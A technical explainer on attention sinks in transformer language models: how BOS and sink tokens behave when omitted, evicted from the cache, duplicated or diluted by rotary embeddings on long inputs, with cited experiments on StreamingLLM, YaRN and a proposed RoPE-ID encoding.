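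With three matches BOS receives 5/8 of the attention, but with 95 it receives only 5%. BOS should lose attention here, because a prior assumption should matter less as evidence accumulates. A bias token's loss of weight on a longer input may therefore be part of the computation, and the effect of that loss depends on what the head uses the token for.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a five-token vocabulary, in which each token depended on the previous two according to randomly generated rules. When the rules for different contexts were independent, additive smoothing was optimal. Models with BOS came close to this optimum and attended to exact matches and BOS, as expected from the construction. The researchers fixed the BOS vector at the neutral value used in the proof, so the experiments do not show that a model would learn that value.

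Models without BOS also came close to the optimum. They instead gave some attention to partial matches, where only one of the two previous tokens matched, and this also kept their predictions from being too confident. When the researchers generated rules that were similar for contexts with the same last token, partial matches became useful evidence, and even models with BOS relied on them. Smoothing is therefore one possible use of BOS, but an induction head can also smooth its predictions without it.

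This use of BOS creates a risk that does not depend on the number of bias tokens. The pseudo-count that suits the training data may be wrong for other data, even if BOS is present and its vector has not changed. Suppose the model has learned α = 1 from fairly unpredictable sequences and then receives one in which A always follows the current context. After three matches, A's probability under the formula is only 4/8, and it takes 31 matches to reach 32/36, or about 89%. Unlike the failure in the counting models, which came from a change in a supposedly constant quantity, this one would come from the pseudo-count staying constant when the new data require a different value.

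## When the token is missing, evicted or duplicated

The counting models failed when the number of their constant tokens changed, and everyday software can change a language model's input in similar ways. A program may omit the BOS token, delete the first tokens from memory during a long conversation, or pass on a text that repeats one token hundreds of times. The damage ranges from almost none to total collapse, depending largely on whether the model's training included anything similar.

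### Omitting the BOS token

Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each. The training sequences were 2,048 tokens long and often contained several documents. They varied where BOS appeared in these sequences and whether a token could attend to earlier documents in its sequence. They then tested the models on 100 new texts, in some cases both with and without BOS.

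| Position of BOS in training | Attention to earlier documents | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Start of every sequence | Allowed | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Start of every sequence | Allowed | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None | Blocked | Text only | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Start of every document | Blocked | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
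| Start of every document | Blocked | Text only | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Start of every sequence | Blocked | BOS and text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Start of every sequence | Blocked | Text only | 0.00% | 7.78 |

In models trained with BOS at the start of every sequence, omitting it removed the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which is an increase in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. Models trained without BOS used whatever token came first as the sink and performed just as well.

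Omitting BOS raised loss by only 0.01 in the model trained with BOS at the start of every document. Long documents often ran over from one training sequence into the next, so the second sequence began mid-document with no BOS. The model's training therefore included both sequences that began with BOS and sequences that did not.

A low sink rate is not harmful in itself. The model with a sink rate of 28.23% had the same loss as the one with 90.56%. The loss rose only when the test input began in a way that never occurred in training.

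It is less clear why the loss rose in those cases. The later tokens had no sink, but the first word also had no BOS to attend to, as every word did in training. Either could have raised the loss. The models are also small, with one training run for each arrangement.

Training practice may also explain why Llama 2 can use either BOS or an ordinary first token as its sink. According to Xiao and colleagues, its developers inserted BOS before they cut the text into training sequences, so most sequences began with an arbitrary token. Peng and colleagues note that developers of open models differ in how they use BOS. A software error that severely harms one model can therefore leave another unaffected.

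### Evicting the first tokens from memory

The cache of stored keys and values grows with every new token. A simple way to limit it is to keep only the most recent entries, but the model's performance then collapses. Xiao and colleagues measured this collapse in Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book.

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
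| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Keeping four tokens from the start of the book prevented the collapse. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so their meaning hardly matters. However, Llama 2 also uses line breaks as sinks within a text, so they are not an entirely neutral replacement.

Evicting the sink changes the weights of all the other tokens. If the sink had a weight of αᵢₛ, the weight of every other token j becomes:

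αᵢⱼ′ = αᵢⱼ / (1 − αᵢₛ)

Evicting a sink token with a weight of 0.80 makes the other attention weights five times larger, and evicting one with a weight of 0.95 makes them twenty times larger. A head that was adding almost nothing then adds the full weighted average of the remaining values. In MIT HAN Lab's account, Xiao describes the first tokens as a pressure valve that eviction removes.

Xiao and colleagues also recomputed the recent tokens' keys and values for every new prediction, instead of reusing the stored ones. The model then predicted well, although it had no more text to work with than when its performance collapsed, so the lost text cannot have caused the collapse. Unfamiliar distances between tokens cannot have caused it either, because both methods keep every distance within the length of the window. But only the recomputed version has a new first token that can become the sink.

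The collapse under eviction is better evidence than the BOS experiment that losing the sink is itself harmful. With eviction, the model computed the stored keys and values while the first tokens were still present, so no unfamiliar first word disturbed them.

Recomputation is slow. Xiao and colleagues instead keep the first four tokens in the cache, a method they call StreamingLLM. It was up to 22.2 times faster per token than recomputation and had nearly the same perplexity, which remained stable over 4 million tokens. StreamingLLM numbers tokens by their place in the cache, not in the original text. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, they get positions 0 to 6, and the next token gets position 7. With rotary embeddings, this means storing the keys before rotation and rotating them at each step.

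Keeping the first tokens also restored accuracy in question answering. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B Chat a continuous stream of school science questions, with a cache of 1,024 tokens. On the easier set, the model answered 0.12% of questions correctly when the cache held only recent tokens, and 91.37% when it also held the first four. It answered 91.29% correctly when given each question separately.

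The damage from eviction varied greatly between models, as this comparison on 400,000 tokens of books shows.

| Model | Cache size | No first tokens kept | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT 7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia 12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

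Without its first tokens, Llama 2's perplexity was 350 times higher, while Falcon's rose by only about half. Position encoding does not explain the difference, since Llama 2, Pythia and Falcon all use rotary embeddings. The sinks may have received different shares of attention in each model, which researchers could check by comparing their attention weights before eviction. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens, but in this table only Llama 2 needed more than one.

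### Training with a sink token or with a sliding window

Xiao and colleagues suspected that some models spread the sink over several tokens because their training sequences had no consistent first token. To test this, they trained two models with 160 million parameters, one with a learned sink token at the start of every training sample. The table gives both models' perplexity on a book with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

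| Model | No first tokens kept | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| With learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

A dedicated sink makes a model's dependence on its first tokens simpler to manage but doesn't reduce it. The model with the learned token needed to keep only that token, as predicted, and did about as well as the ordinary model on seven standard tests. But evicting all the first tokens made its perplexity 69 times higher, while the ordinary model's rose by only about half.

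Mistral 7B v0.1, by contrast, was trained with a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, so the first tokens of longer texts fell outside the window. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked the model for it at the end. In texts of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model found the number in all six trials where the number was within the window, although the cache no longer held any of the first tokens.

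This suggests that a model can learn to work without its first tokens. Gu and colleagues found that models trained with a sliding window have a sink on the first token of the text, but not on the first token of each window. Later tokens must therefore do without a sink or use other tokens as sinks, such as full stops, which were common in the repetitive filler text. Finding a number is also a narrower test than predicting the text of a book.

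Peng and colleagues suggest that sliding windows explain Mistral's reliance on BOS, but the BOS-swapping experiment used v0.3, and Mistral had already removed the sliding window in v0.2. v0.3 may have kept a dependence that developed in earlier training, but no one seems to have tested this.

### Stable output without memory

Keeping the sink does not preserve information from the discarded text, because the first token's key and value do not depend on later tokens.

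Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, measured stability and memory separately, using a cache of 2,048 tokens and a stream of 128,000. To test memory, they gave the model a random fact with four possible values, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and asked for it up to eight cache lengths later.

| Method | Perplexity at end of stream, relative to 2,000 tokens | Recall after eight cache lengths |
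|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens only | 5.40 | 25% |
| Four first tokens and recent tokens | 1.04 | 25% |
| Recomputing the recent tokens | 1.02 | 25% |
| Four first tokens, recent tokens and a searchable store | 1.05 | 78% |

While the fact was still in the cache, recall was 97–98% with or without the first tokens. Doubling the cache doubled the distance at which recall failed, but keeping the first eight tokens instead of the first four did not help. Cao and colleagues describe the model only as a pretrained decoder, so its perplexity figures are hard to compare with those for other models. The recall result depends less on the choice of model, because a token that has left the cache can affect the output only through later tokens that attended to it.

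Information from an evicted token can still travel forward indirectly, because a more recent token may have taken it in before the eviction and could pass it on through successive layers. Mistral's developers calculated a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens for their model. But Kannekanti and colleagues found that the model retrieved the number in all 72 trials where the number was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was at least 4,098 tokens away. With the window turned off, the same model found the number at every position they tested in texts of 8,000 tokens, so the window caused the limit.

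Perplexity can remain low without this older text because the next word usually depends most on recent words. Xiao and colleagues found that enlarging the cache did not always lower perplexity. Falcon 7B's rose from 12.34 with a cache of 1,024 tokens to 12.84 with 2,048.

Short tests can hide the loss of memory in the same way. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) gave existing models a window that included the first four tokens, without retraining them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The first column of scores averages six tests of knowledge and common sense, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and RULER tests the use of long texts.

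| Tokens available | Six short tests | GSM8K | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.7% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| First 4 and latest 60 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| First 4 and latest 508 | – | 41.7% | 22.7% |

Across 11 models, the smallest window preserved an average of 99% of the score on the short tests. Those tests are scored only by comparing the probabilities of ready-made answers. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, and 60 tokens are probably too few to hold both the problem and the working.

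Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues still recommend windows with sinks when memory is tight, because these windows outperformed most of the alternatives that replace softmax attention with a more efficient kind. They did not test cache methods that choose which older tokens to keep, but note that these might do better.

### Long runs of one token

When a text repeats one token many times, the later layers receive many tokens that resemble sinks. When asked to repeat a word, models as different as ChatGPT and Llama 2 can fail and start to produce unrelated text.

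Yona and colleagues traced this failure to the way a model detects its first token, by its unmixed attention output. A token at the end of a long run of copies gets almost the same output, because nearly all the values it averages are identical. Suppose it attends equally to k other tokens, with an average value u, and to n copies with value v, including itself. Its output is then:

o = (k × u + n × v) / (k + n)

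Ten other tokens make up 10% of the output when there are 90 copies of the repeated token, and 1% when there are 990. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the number of copies grows, the last copy's representation approaches the one it would have as the only token in the input.

The proof covers rotary embeddings and any other bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, but not GPT-2, whose position vectors make the copies differ. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) compared five models with different position encodings and found that repeated tokens significantly changed the pattern of sinks.

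When a prompt repeats one token many times in a row, the neurons in Llama 2 that enlarge the first token's vector also respond to the copies. Attention to the copies in the middle layers then becomes as strong as attention to the first token of an ordinary sentence. This takes hundreds or thousands of copies, depending on the model. Ordinary text rarely contains such long runs, so a model gets little training in distinguishing the copies from a first token.

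To see why duplication would be harmful, take the earlier example of a sink with a score of 6, and add 100 content tokens with a score of 0 and one matching token with a score of 9. With one sink, the matching token gets 94% of the attention. With 100 identical sinks, it gets only 17%. Duplication can therefore prevent a head from switching on, while eviction can prevent it from switching off. These scores are hypothetical, and rotary embeddings would give the copies somewhat different scores.

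The example also helps explain why Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of zero for repeated tokens in Llama 3 8B. If 100 tokens share the attention equally, the first gets at most 1%, far below the 30% threshold. Because the sink rate is based only on the first token, it can be zero both when an input has no sinks and when it has too many.

Yona and colleagues' remedy limits the neuron that creates the sink. While the model reads a prompt, the edit records the neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low, and uses that value for every later token. It also prevents new sinks from forming as the model writes. Across three models and five standard tests, most scores changed by less than one percentage point. The largest change was a 1.83-point drop for Llama 1 on a test of truthfulness.

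The edit changes little besides the false marks, so it gives more direct evidence of cause than removing BOS does. However, the evidence that it restores correct repetition is a set of example outputs, with no success rate. Some tokens do not create sinks no matter how often they occur, and the details of the first layer's behaviour were specific to Llama 2. Yona and colleagues found that certain mixtures of different tokens could trigger the same neurons, so filtering out repeated words would not solve the problem. Repetition can sometimes cause models to reveal text from their training data, but it is still unclear how the false sinks lead to this.

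### Diffusion models, whose sinks move

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of mask tokens and replace them with words over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Every token can attend to every other. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) found sinks in three such models, but many of these sinks changed position from one step to the next.

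Where sinks formed and how they moved depended on the model. In LLaDA 8B, which was trained from scratch, sinks formed on punctuation, white space and end-of-text tokens, and tended to move right as the model filled in the text. In Dream 7B, which started from the weights of a left-to-right model, they often began at the rightmost mask token and moved left. MMaDA 8B had fewer sinks, and most stayed in place.

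Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks in every head and layer. The table gives the proportion of GSM8K problems each model solved, and includes Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model, for comparison.

| Sinks blocked | Dream 7B | LLaDA 8B | MMaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 76% | 54% | 85% |
| 1 | 79% | 75% | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 78% | 73% | 54% | 2% |
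| 10 | 75% | 55% | 37% | 1% |

Blocking one sink severely degraded Llama's performance but lowered the diffusion models' scores by no more than three points. On a programming test, Llama's accuracy fell from 66% to zero, while none of the diffusion models lost accuracy. Blocking ten sinks substantially degraded LLaDA and MMaDA, so the diffusion models still seem to depend on sinks. They may tolerate losing one because several other tokens can serve as sinks.

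The comparison is not quite equal, because Rulli and colleagues chose the tokens to block in different ways. For Llama, they used the attention of the last token alone. For the diffusion models, they identified the sinks at one step and blocked them at the next, by which time some might have moved. That movement cannot fully explain the diffusion models' tolerance, because MMaDA's sinks were mostly fixed and it also tolerated the loss of one.

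Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are robust because they fill in only the words they are most confident about at each step. Blocking a sink might lower the model's confidence in the affected words and delay them until a later step. They did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the sinks move during generation, so the model has less opportunity to depend on a single token.

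*One Token Is Enough* (2026) treats this movement as a possible source of instability and proposes adding one dedicated sink token to diffusion models. If those models respond to training as Xiao and colleagues' small model did, the added token would also make them more vulnerable to its loss.

### Regular supply and dependence

Most of these results fit the rule that the more regularly a token appears in a usable position during training, the more the model depends on it. Gu and colleagues' experiments support part of this rule. When they put the same token second or third in every training sequence, that token became the sink instead of the first token.

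Appearing regularly is not enough to make a token a sink if it comes too late. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, a fixed token in second place drew attention away from the first token, but one about 16 places into the text did not. This is unlikely to be a visibility problem, since almost all later tokens could still attend to it. The tokens before it may also need a sink, in which case it would be simpler for the model to use the first token throughout.

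Another experiment by Gu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the rule. They replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, which made both equally irregular. The sink rate was then 14.08% on the second token but only 1.98% on the first. When they randomised only the second token, the sink stayed on the first, with a rate of 20.99%.

Llama 2, MPT, Pythia and Falcon all had access to the first tokens throughout each training sequence, yet evicting them was catastrophic for Llama 2 and fairly mild for Falcon. Regular access seems to allow a model to develop a strong dependence on these tokens, but it doesn't explain how much damage their loss will do.

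A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with BOS at the start of 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% of sequences, then omit it from all their inputs. Results from models that saw BOS at the start of every document suggest that some exposure to texts without it protects models well, but we don't know how little exposure would be enough.

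## Longer inputs with rotary positions: how the sink loses its attention

A sink can fail even when its token is present and unchanged. When a text is longer than those a model saw in training, rotary embeddings turn keys and queries through unfamiliar angles, and the sink's share of attention can fall towards zero. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to the geometry of keys and queries, and argues that it makes these models break down on long texts. The paper gives strong evidence that rotation takes attention away from the sink, but much weaker evidence that this loss causes the breakdown.

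*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) reports that perplexity can rise above 1,000 on inputs longer than the training length, about as high as an untrained model's.

### Opposed clusters of keys and queries

Wertheimer and colleagues found that, within a head in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, the keys all point in roughly one direction and the queries in another, and the average dot product between a key and a query is negative. This differs from the common picture of attention as a search for near neighbours, in which keys and queries spread out around the origin and each query finds the few keys that point the same way. In Llama 3, a single direction accounts on average for more than 75% of the spread of a head's keys or queries around the origin, though the share ranges from about half to nearly all.

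Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so a head works equally well whether ordinary keys score −10 and a matching key 0, or ordinary keys score 0 and a matching key 10. With opposed clusters, a key can therefore win without pointing towards the query, as long as it does not point away. The sink's key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero, which beats a crowd of negative scores. If the sink scores 0 and 8,000 other keys score −10, the sink's weight is:

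1 / (1 + 8,000 × e⁻¹⁰) = 0.73

A key that matches the query can still take over by scoring above zero.

The same geometry may explain why heads don't attend to the current token when they have no relevant information to retrieve. That would require every token's key to align with its own query, which is harder than placing one key near the origin when the key and query clusters lie apart.

Rotation is not what creates the sink, since Gu and colleagues also found sinks in models with no position encoding.

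### A short key or an aligned key

Other researchers agree that the sink's key is short but disagree that its score is close to zero. Gu and colleagues, who also studied Llama 3 8B, found that the key points in the direction of the queries, as described earlier. *KeyDiff* (2025) confirms that the mean key and the mean query point away from each other in every head, but argues that a short sink key can only get a high score by being as parallel as possible to the queries. *SinkRouter* (2026) finds that BOS keys are shorter than those of ordinary tokens, so it also attributes the dominance of BOS to direction.

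Both properties can contribute. In Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues measured cosine similarities with the query of about −0.20 for ordinary keys and 0.50 for the sink's key. If an ordinary key pointing straight at a query would score 50, and the sink's key is a fifth as long, then ordinary keys score −10 and the sink scores 5. Two-thirds of the sink's 15-point lead comes from the ordinary keys' negative scores, and one-third from its own alignment with the query. These lengths are invented, so the real proportions may be quite different.

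In long texts, a sink score that is near zero because the key is short stays near zero however far the key is rotated, so the sink loses attention only if other keys' scores rise above its own. If the score depends on the alignment between query and key, rotation can also lower it even when the other scores don't change.

Chen and colleagues found that two of the 128 entries in a head supply about 75% of the positive part of the sink's score. In about 80% of heads, these two entries form a single rotary pair, usually one of the slowest. They take this as evidence that the model shields the sink from rotation. With Llama 2's base of 10,000, however, a pair in that region still turns roughly 90° over the 4,096 tokens of a training text and 180° over 8,192. If the pair's contribution peaked in the middle of the trained range, it would stay at or above 71% of its maximum throughout training but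 fall to −71% at a distance of 8,192 tokens. Chen and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens, so their measurements don't show whether this happens.

### How rotation makes the clusters overlap

Each rotary pair contributes to the score between a query and a key m tokens apart:

A × cos(φ + mω)

A is the product of the lengths of the two vectors within that pair, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and ω is the angle the pair turns per token. If the two parts point in opposite directions, φ is 180° and the contribution starts at −A, then reaches +A after half a turn.

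Fast pairs pass through every angle many times in any training text, so a model cannot rely on them to keep scores negative. Slow pairs do not complete even one full turn during training. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) calls the boundary between the two groups the critical dimension. For a head of 128 entries with a base of 10,000 and training texts of 4,096 tokens, the first 92 entries complete at least one turn and the last 36 do not.

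Llama 3 has a base of 500,000, so its pairs turn more slowly. By the same calculation, 35 of its 64 pairs complete a turn within its training length of 8,192 tokens, and 11 more do so within 65,536. On the longer text, those 11 pairs can make positive contributions that did not occur in training.

Wertheimer and colleagues observed the effect in all three models. Within the training length, rotation pushed keys and queries further apart, and their average similarity kept falling as the text grew. It began to rise only beyond the training length, which is about 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for Llama and Gemma. This link to training length suggests that each model learned clusters suited to the range of rotations that occurred in training. The clusters changed little with length before rotation was applied.

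### The stable-rank theorem

To confirm that the clusters disperse in all 128 dimensions, and not just in a two-dimensional plot, Wertheimer and colleagues used a quantity called stable rank. They collect a head's keys in a matrix with one row per token. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_d of this matrix measure its spread around the origin in perpendicular directions, from widest to narrowest. Then:

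stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the keys lie along one line, and d if they spread equally in every direction. Rotation does not change any vector's length, so the sum in the numerator stays the same. If rotation reduces the widest spread, the spread in other directions must grow.

The theorem applies to an idealised cluster where every key is a multiple of the same vector v and the keys' lengths vary little from one token to the next. Let p be the largest share of v's squared length that falls in any one rotary pair. As the text grows without limit, rotation multiplies the stable rank by 2/p.

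If all of v lies in one pair, p is 1 and the rotated keys lie on a circle, with a stable rank of 2. If v is spread evenly over the 64 pairs of a 128-entry head, p is 1/64 and the stable rank rises to 128, so the original direction no longer stands out. Rotation therefore at least doubles the stable rank of such a cluster.

This result describes the limit for any model with rotary embeddings, whatever its training length, and does not involve the sink. Real texts never come close to that limit, since the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions in Llama 3 needs more than two million tokens for a single turn. The measurements better show when the trouble starts. Under rotation, the largest singular value of Llama 3's clusters fell slowly up to about 4,000 tokens and faster after 8,000.

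### The fall in Llama 3's sink weight

In Llama 3 8B, the sink weight varied widely but showed no downward trend up to the training length. It then fell sharply and approached zero as the text got longer. Over the same range, the highest key score for a given query rose steadily.

Wertheimer and colleagues then recalculated both quantities from the unrotated keys and queries. The sink weight and the highest score both stayed roughly constant at all lengths. Within the training length, the sink weight was somewhat lower than with rotation, probably because rotation pushes the clusters further apart at those distances.

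Both sets of figures come from the same pass through the unmodified model. Running the model without rotation would have disrupted every layer, whereas this comparison isolates the rotation step in each one. It is convincing for two reasons. Both calculations include the same number of keys, so competition from additional keys cannot explain the difference. The vectors also still formed clusters before rotation in later layers, even though the input to those layers came from layers where the sink had already lost its attention.

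A small overlap can cause such a fall. In the example above, increasing the number of keys from 8,000 to 64,000 lowers the sink's weight from 0.73 to 0.26. If the scores of 1% of those keys also rise from −10 to 1, the weight drops to 0.0006.

### Position interpolation and YaRN

If unfamiliar rotation is the problem, rotating the vectors more slowly can avoid it. Position interpolation does this by dividing every position by a constant. For a model trained on 4,096 tokens and a text of 16,384, dividing by four keeps every angle within the trained range. But it also leaves neighbouring tokens only a quarter as far apart in angle, which makes them harder to distinguish.

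*Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with two refinements. NTK-aware interpolation raises the base, which slows the slowest pairs most. YaRN leaves the fastest pairs almost unchanged and slows the slowest by the full factor. It also scales the attention scores to compensate for the longer text.

According to Wertheimer and colleagues, only the slow pairs matter for the sink, because they keep the clusters apart. Position interpolation and YaRN stop these pairs from turning further than they did in training, so ordinary keys keep their negative scores and the sink's near-zero score remains higher. Wertheimer and colleagues suggest that the designers of these methods may not have intended this effect.

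Zhong and colleagues found that the attention patterns recover. On texts of 8,192 tokens, they compared versions of Llama 2 7B with Llama 3, whose training included texts of that length. The difference between the average attention distributions was 2.57 with plain RoPE, 2.29 with position interpolation, 1.72 with YaRN and 1.68 with the NTK method. However, these figures are averages over whole distributions and don't separate the sink from the other tokens.

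YaRN can also restore lost abilities without retraining. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 345-million-parameter model on texts of 8,000 tokens and tested whether it could retrieve a single hidden item. Its accuracy was 100% at 8,000 tokens and 0% at 16,000. With YaRN, it was 99% at 16,000 tokens, 74% at 64,000 and 44% at 128,000. The weights were the same, so even without YaRN the model must have had most of what it needed for the task.

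### RoPE-ID

Wertheimer and colleagues derive two conditions that a rotary model must meet to handle longer texts. The clusters must stay partly separated at any text length, so that ordinary keys don't draw too much attention away from the sink. They must also reach their closest approach within the training length, so that longer texts never produce more overlap than the model was trained on.

RoPE-ID, short for "RoPE In Distribution", is their design for new models. It rotates only half the channels (the entries of each query and key) and leaves the rest alone, which preserves some separation permanently. The slowest rotating pair completes two full turns within the training length, so no unfamiliar angles remain. The fastest completes a turn every 32 tokens instead of about every six, because very fast rotation makes position hard to distinguish from content. One version also multiplies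 the scores on a text of n tokens by a scaling factor:

(1 + 0.1 × ln(n / 4,096))²

The factor applies only beyond 4,096 tokens and is about 1.3 at 16,384.

Wertheimer and colleagues tested the design by training models with about 1 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, in texts of 4,096 tokens. The scores below are averages over RULER's 13 tasks. The second and third columns show whether each model meets the two conditions, according to their analysis.

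| Model | Clusters stay partly separated | Greatest overlap occurs in training | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoPE | No | No | 39.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| RoPE on half the channels | Yes | No | 43.07 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Fast rotation on all channels | No | Nearly | 16.04 | 7.60 | 2.37 |
| RoPE-ID | Yes | Yes | 39.15 | 29.71 | 14.29 |
| RoPE-ID with scaling | Yes | Yes | 39.15 | 35.64 | 30.83 |
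| Plain RoPE with YaRN | Yes | Yes | 40.24 | 35.55 | 30.25 |

Only the models that meet both conditions remain useful at 16,000 tokens. YaRN and RoPE-ID with scaling perform about equally well, but YaRN requires the final length of the text in advance. The half-point gap between plain RoPE and YaRN at 4,000 tokens is not meaningful, since their scores match on 12 of the 13 tasks.

Fast rotation on every channel gives a stable but weak model. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) describes a similar weakness in models whose base is too small. A small base also makes the slow pairs rotate faster, and these models keep low perplexity on long texts but cannot retrieve information from them.

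Results on RULER were similar for models with 3 billion parameters. At 16,000 tokens, RoPE-ID with scaling scored 42.0 and YaRN scored 40.14. On LongBench, which has more realistic tasks such as answering questions about documents, YaRN scored higher at that length, 19.63 to 17.94.

### Does losing the sink cause the collapse?

Losing a sink can be enough to ruin a model's output. When Xiao and colleagues evicted the first tokens from the cache, perplexity rose sharply even though every distance between tokens stayed within the trained range. But a long text changes much more than the sink weight, and rotation could damage attention in several ways at once.

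Wertheimer and colleagues measured sink weight in Llama 3 8B, but accuracy in their own 1B and 3B models. They checked the clusters in the 1B models and found the expected behaviour, but did not report how quickly those models' sinks lost weight. In Llama 3 the sink weight decays over a range of lengths, while the 1B model's RULER score is already close to zero at twice the training length. If accuracy in a single model collapsed while the sink still had most of its attention, that would cast serious doubt on the causal claim.

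The table also supports the sink account less than it appears to. Leaving half the channels unrotated keeps the clusters partly apart. Wertheimer and colleagues expected this to soften the collapse, but it made almost no difference. Fast rotation on all channels lets the clusters merge completely, yet that model declined gradually. Both models that collapsed encountered unfamiliar rotations, whether or not their clusters stayed partly apart. This fits the sink account, since a model might depend on the exact degree of separation it had in training, but it fits just as well with the older and simpler explanation that attention scores go wrong at angles the model has never seen.

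Wertheimer and colleagues varied the fraction of channels that rotate in RoPE-ID, and one variant is harder to explain. With a quarter of the channels rotating, the model scored 41.59, 38.75 and 36.41 at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, better at every length than with half. With an eighth, it scored 46.30, 35.12 and 2.18. This last variant should have had the best-protected clusters, because seven-eighths of its channels didn't rotate, but it still collapsed at 16,000 tokens. Wertheimer and colleagues suspect that with so few rotating channels, the model learned to infer position from gradual drift in its vectors, which fails on longer texts. If so, a model can collapse for reasons unrelated to overlapping clusters.

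Rotation can also harm retrieval without involving a sink. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe two such failures. Rotation alone may reverse a query's preference for one key over another when the distance changes. Moving a key by one position may also change its score too little for the head to distinguish neighbouring tokens. They prove that, under certain conditions, a given preference must have at least one of these problems beyond some context length. By changing how strongly the fast pairs contribute, without retraining, they raised accuracy on individual tasks by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3 8B and 25 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The sink account, however, places the damage in the slow pairs.

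Some models fail on long texts without any unfamiliar rotation. Hu and colleagues tested HoPE, an encoding that keeps only the fast pairs and leaves the other channels unrotated, much like RoPE-ID. With full attention, accuracy at retrieving one hidden item was 99% at twice the training length, 75% at four times and zero at sixteen times. In *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026), models with no position encoding retrieved 2.5% of hidden items at 1.5 times the training length and none at twice the length or more. The sinks in these models may also have lost attention, since a longer text always adds tokens that compete for it, but unfamiliar rotation cannot have been the cause.

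Wertheimer and colleagues extended their 1B models to 128,000 tokens with further training. At that length, the RULER score was 12.25 with YaRN, 19.78 with RoPE-ID and 29.23 with both. They conclude that the two methods correct different faults. If both worked only by protecting the sink, combining them should have added little.

The benefit of score scaling is ambiguous for a similar reason. Scaling more than doubled RoPE-ID's result at 16,000 tokens, from 14.29 to 30.83. Multiplying scores by 1.3 makes a matching key stand out more. It also gives the sink more weight, because it lowers an ordinary score of −10 to −13 but leaves a sink's score at 0.

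Models with few sinks provide some indirect support for the sink account. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate on the attention output cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When Qiu's team extended the models beyond their training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 31.7. A higher score is expected if the sink account is right, because the gated model had little sink weight to lose. But the gate also changes what every head can do, which could explain the advantage instead.

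### Restoring only the sink's weight

A direct test would give the sink its normal weight on a long text and leave everything else as rotation has made it. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight w, and would have given it w* if rotation had stayed within the trained range. Adding the following number to the sink's score restores w*:

δ = ln(w* / (1 − w*)) − ln(w / (1 − w))

Raising the sink's weight from 0.01 to 0.80 requires a δ of about 6. The weights of all the other tokens shrink to about a fifth of what they were, but their proportions stay the same. So if rotation has put the wrong key ahead of the right one, the wrong key stays ahead.

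The target w* must differ for each head and each token, because a fixed high target would suppress a head's output just when it has something to retrieve. One way to get suitable targets is to run the same text through the same model with YaRN and record the sink weights. YaRN's recovery would also be the benchmark. If restoring the sink alone recovered most of the performance that YaRN recovers, sink loss would be the main cause of the collapse. If it restored perplexity but not retrieval, losing the sink would explain the incoherent output, and scrambled attention among the other keys would explain the failure to find information.

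The equally important reverse experiment would leave YaRN on, so that the other keys keep their proper order, and lower the sink's weight to its level under plain RoPE. If the model then collapsed, that would show that losing the sink is enough to cause collapse at these lengths, and not only after eviction.

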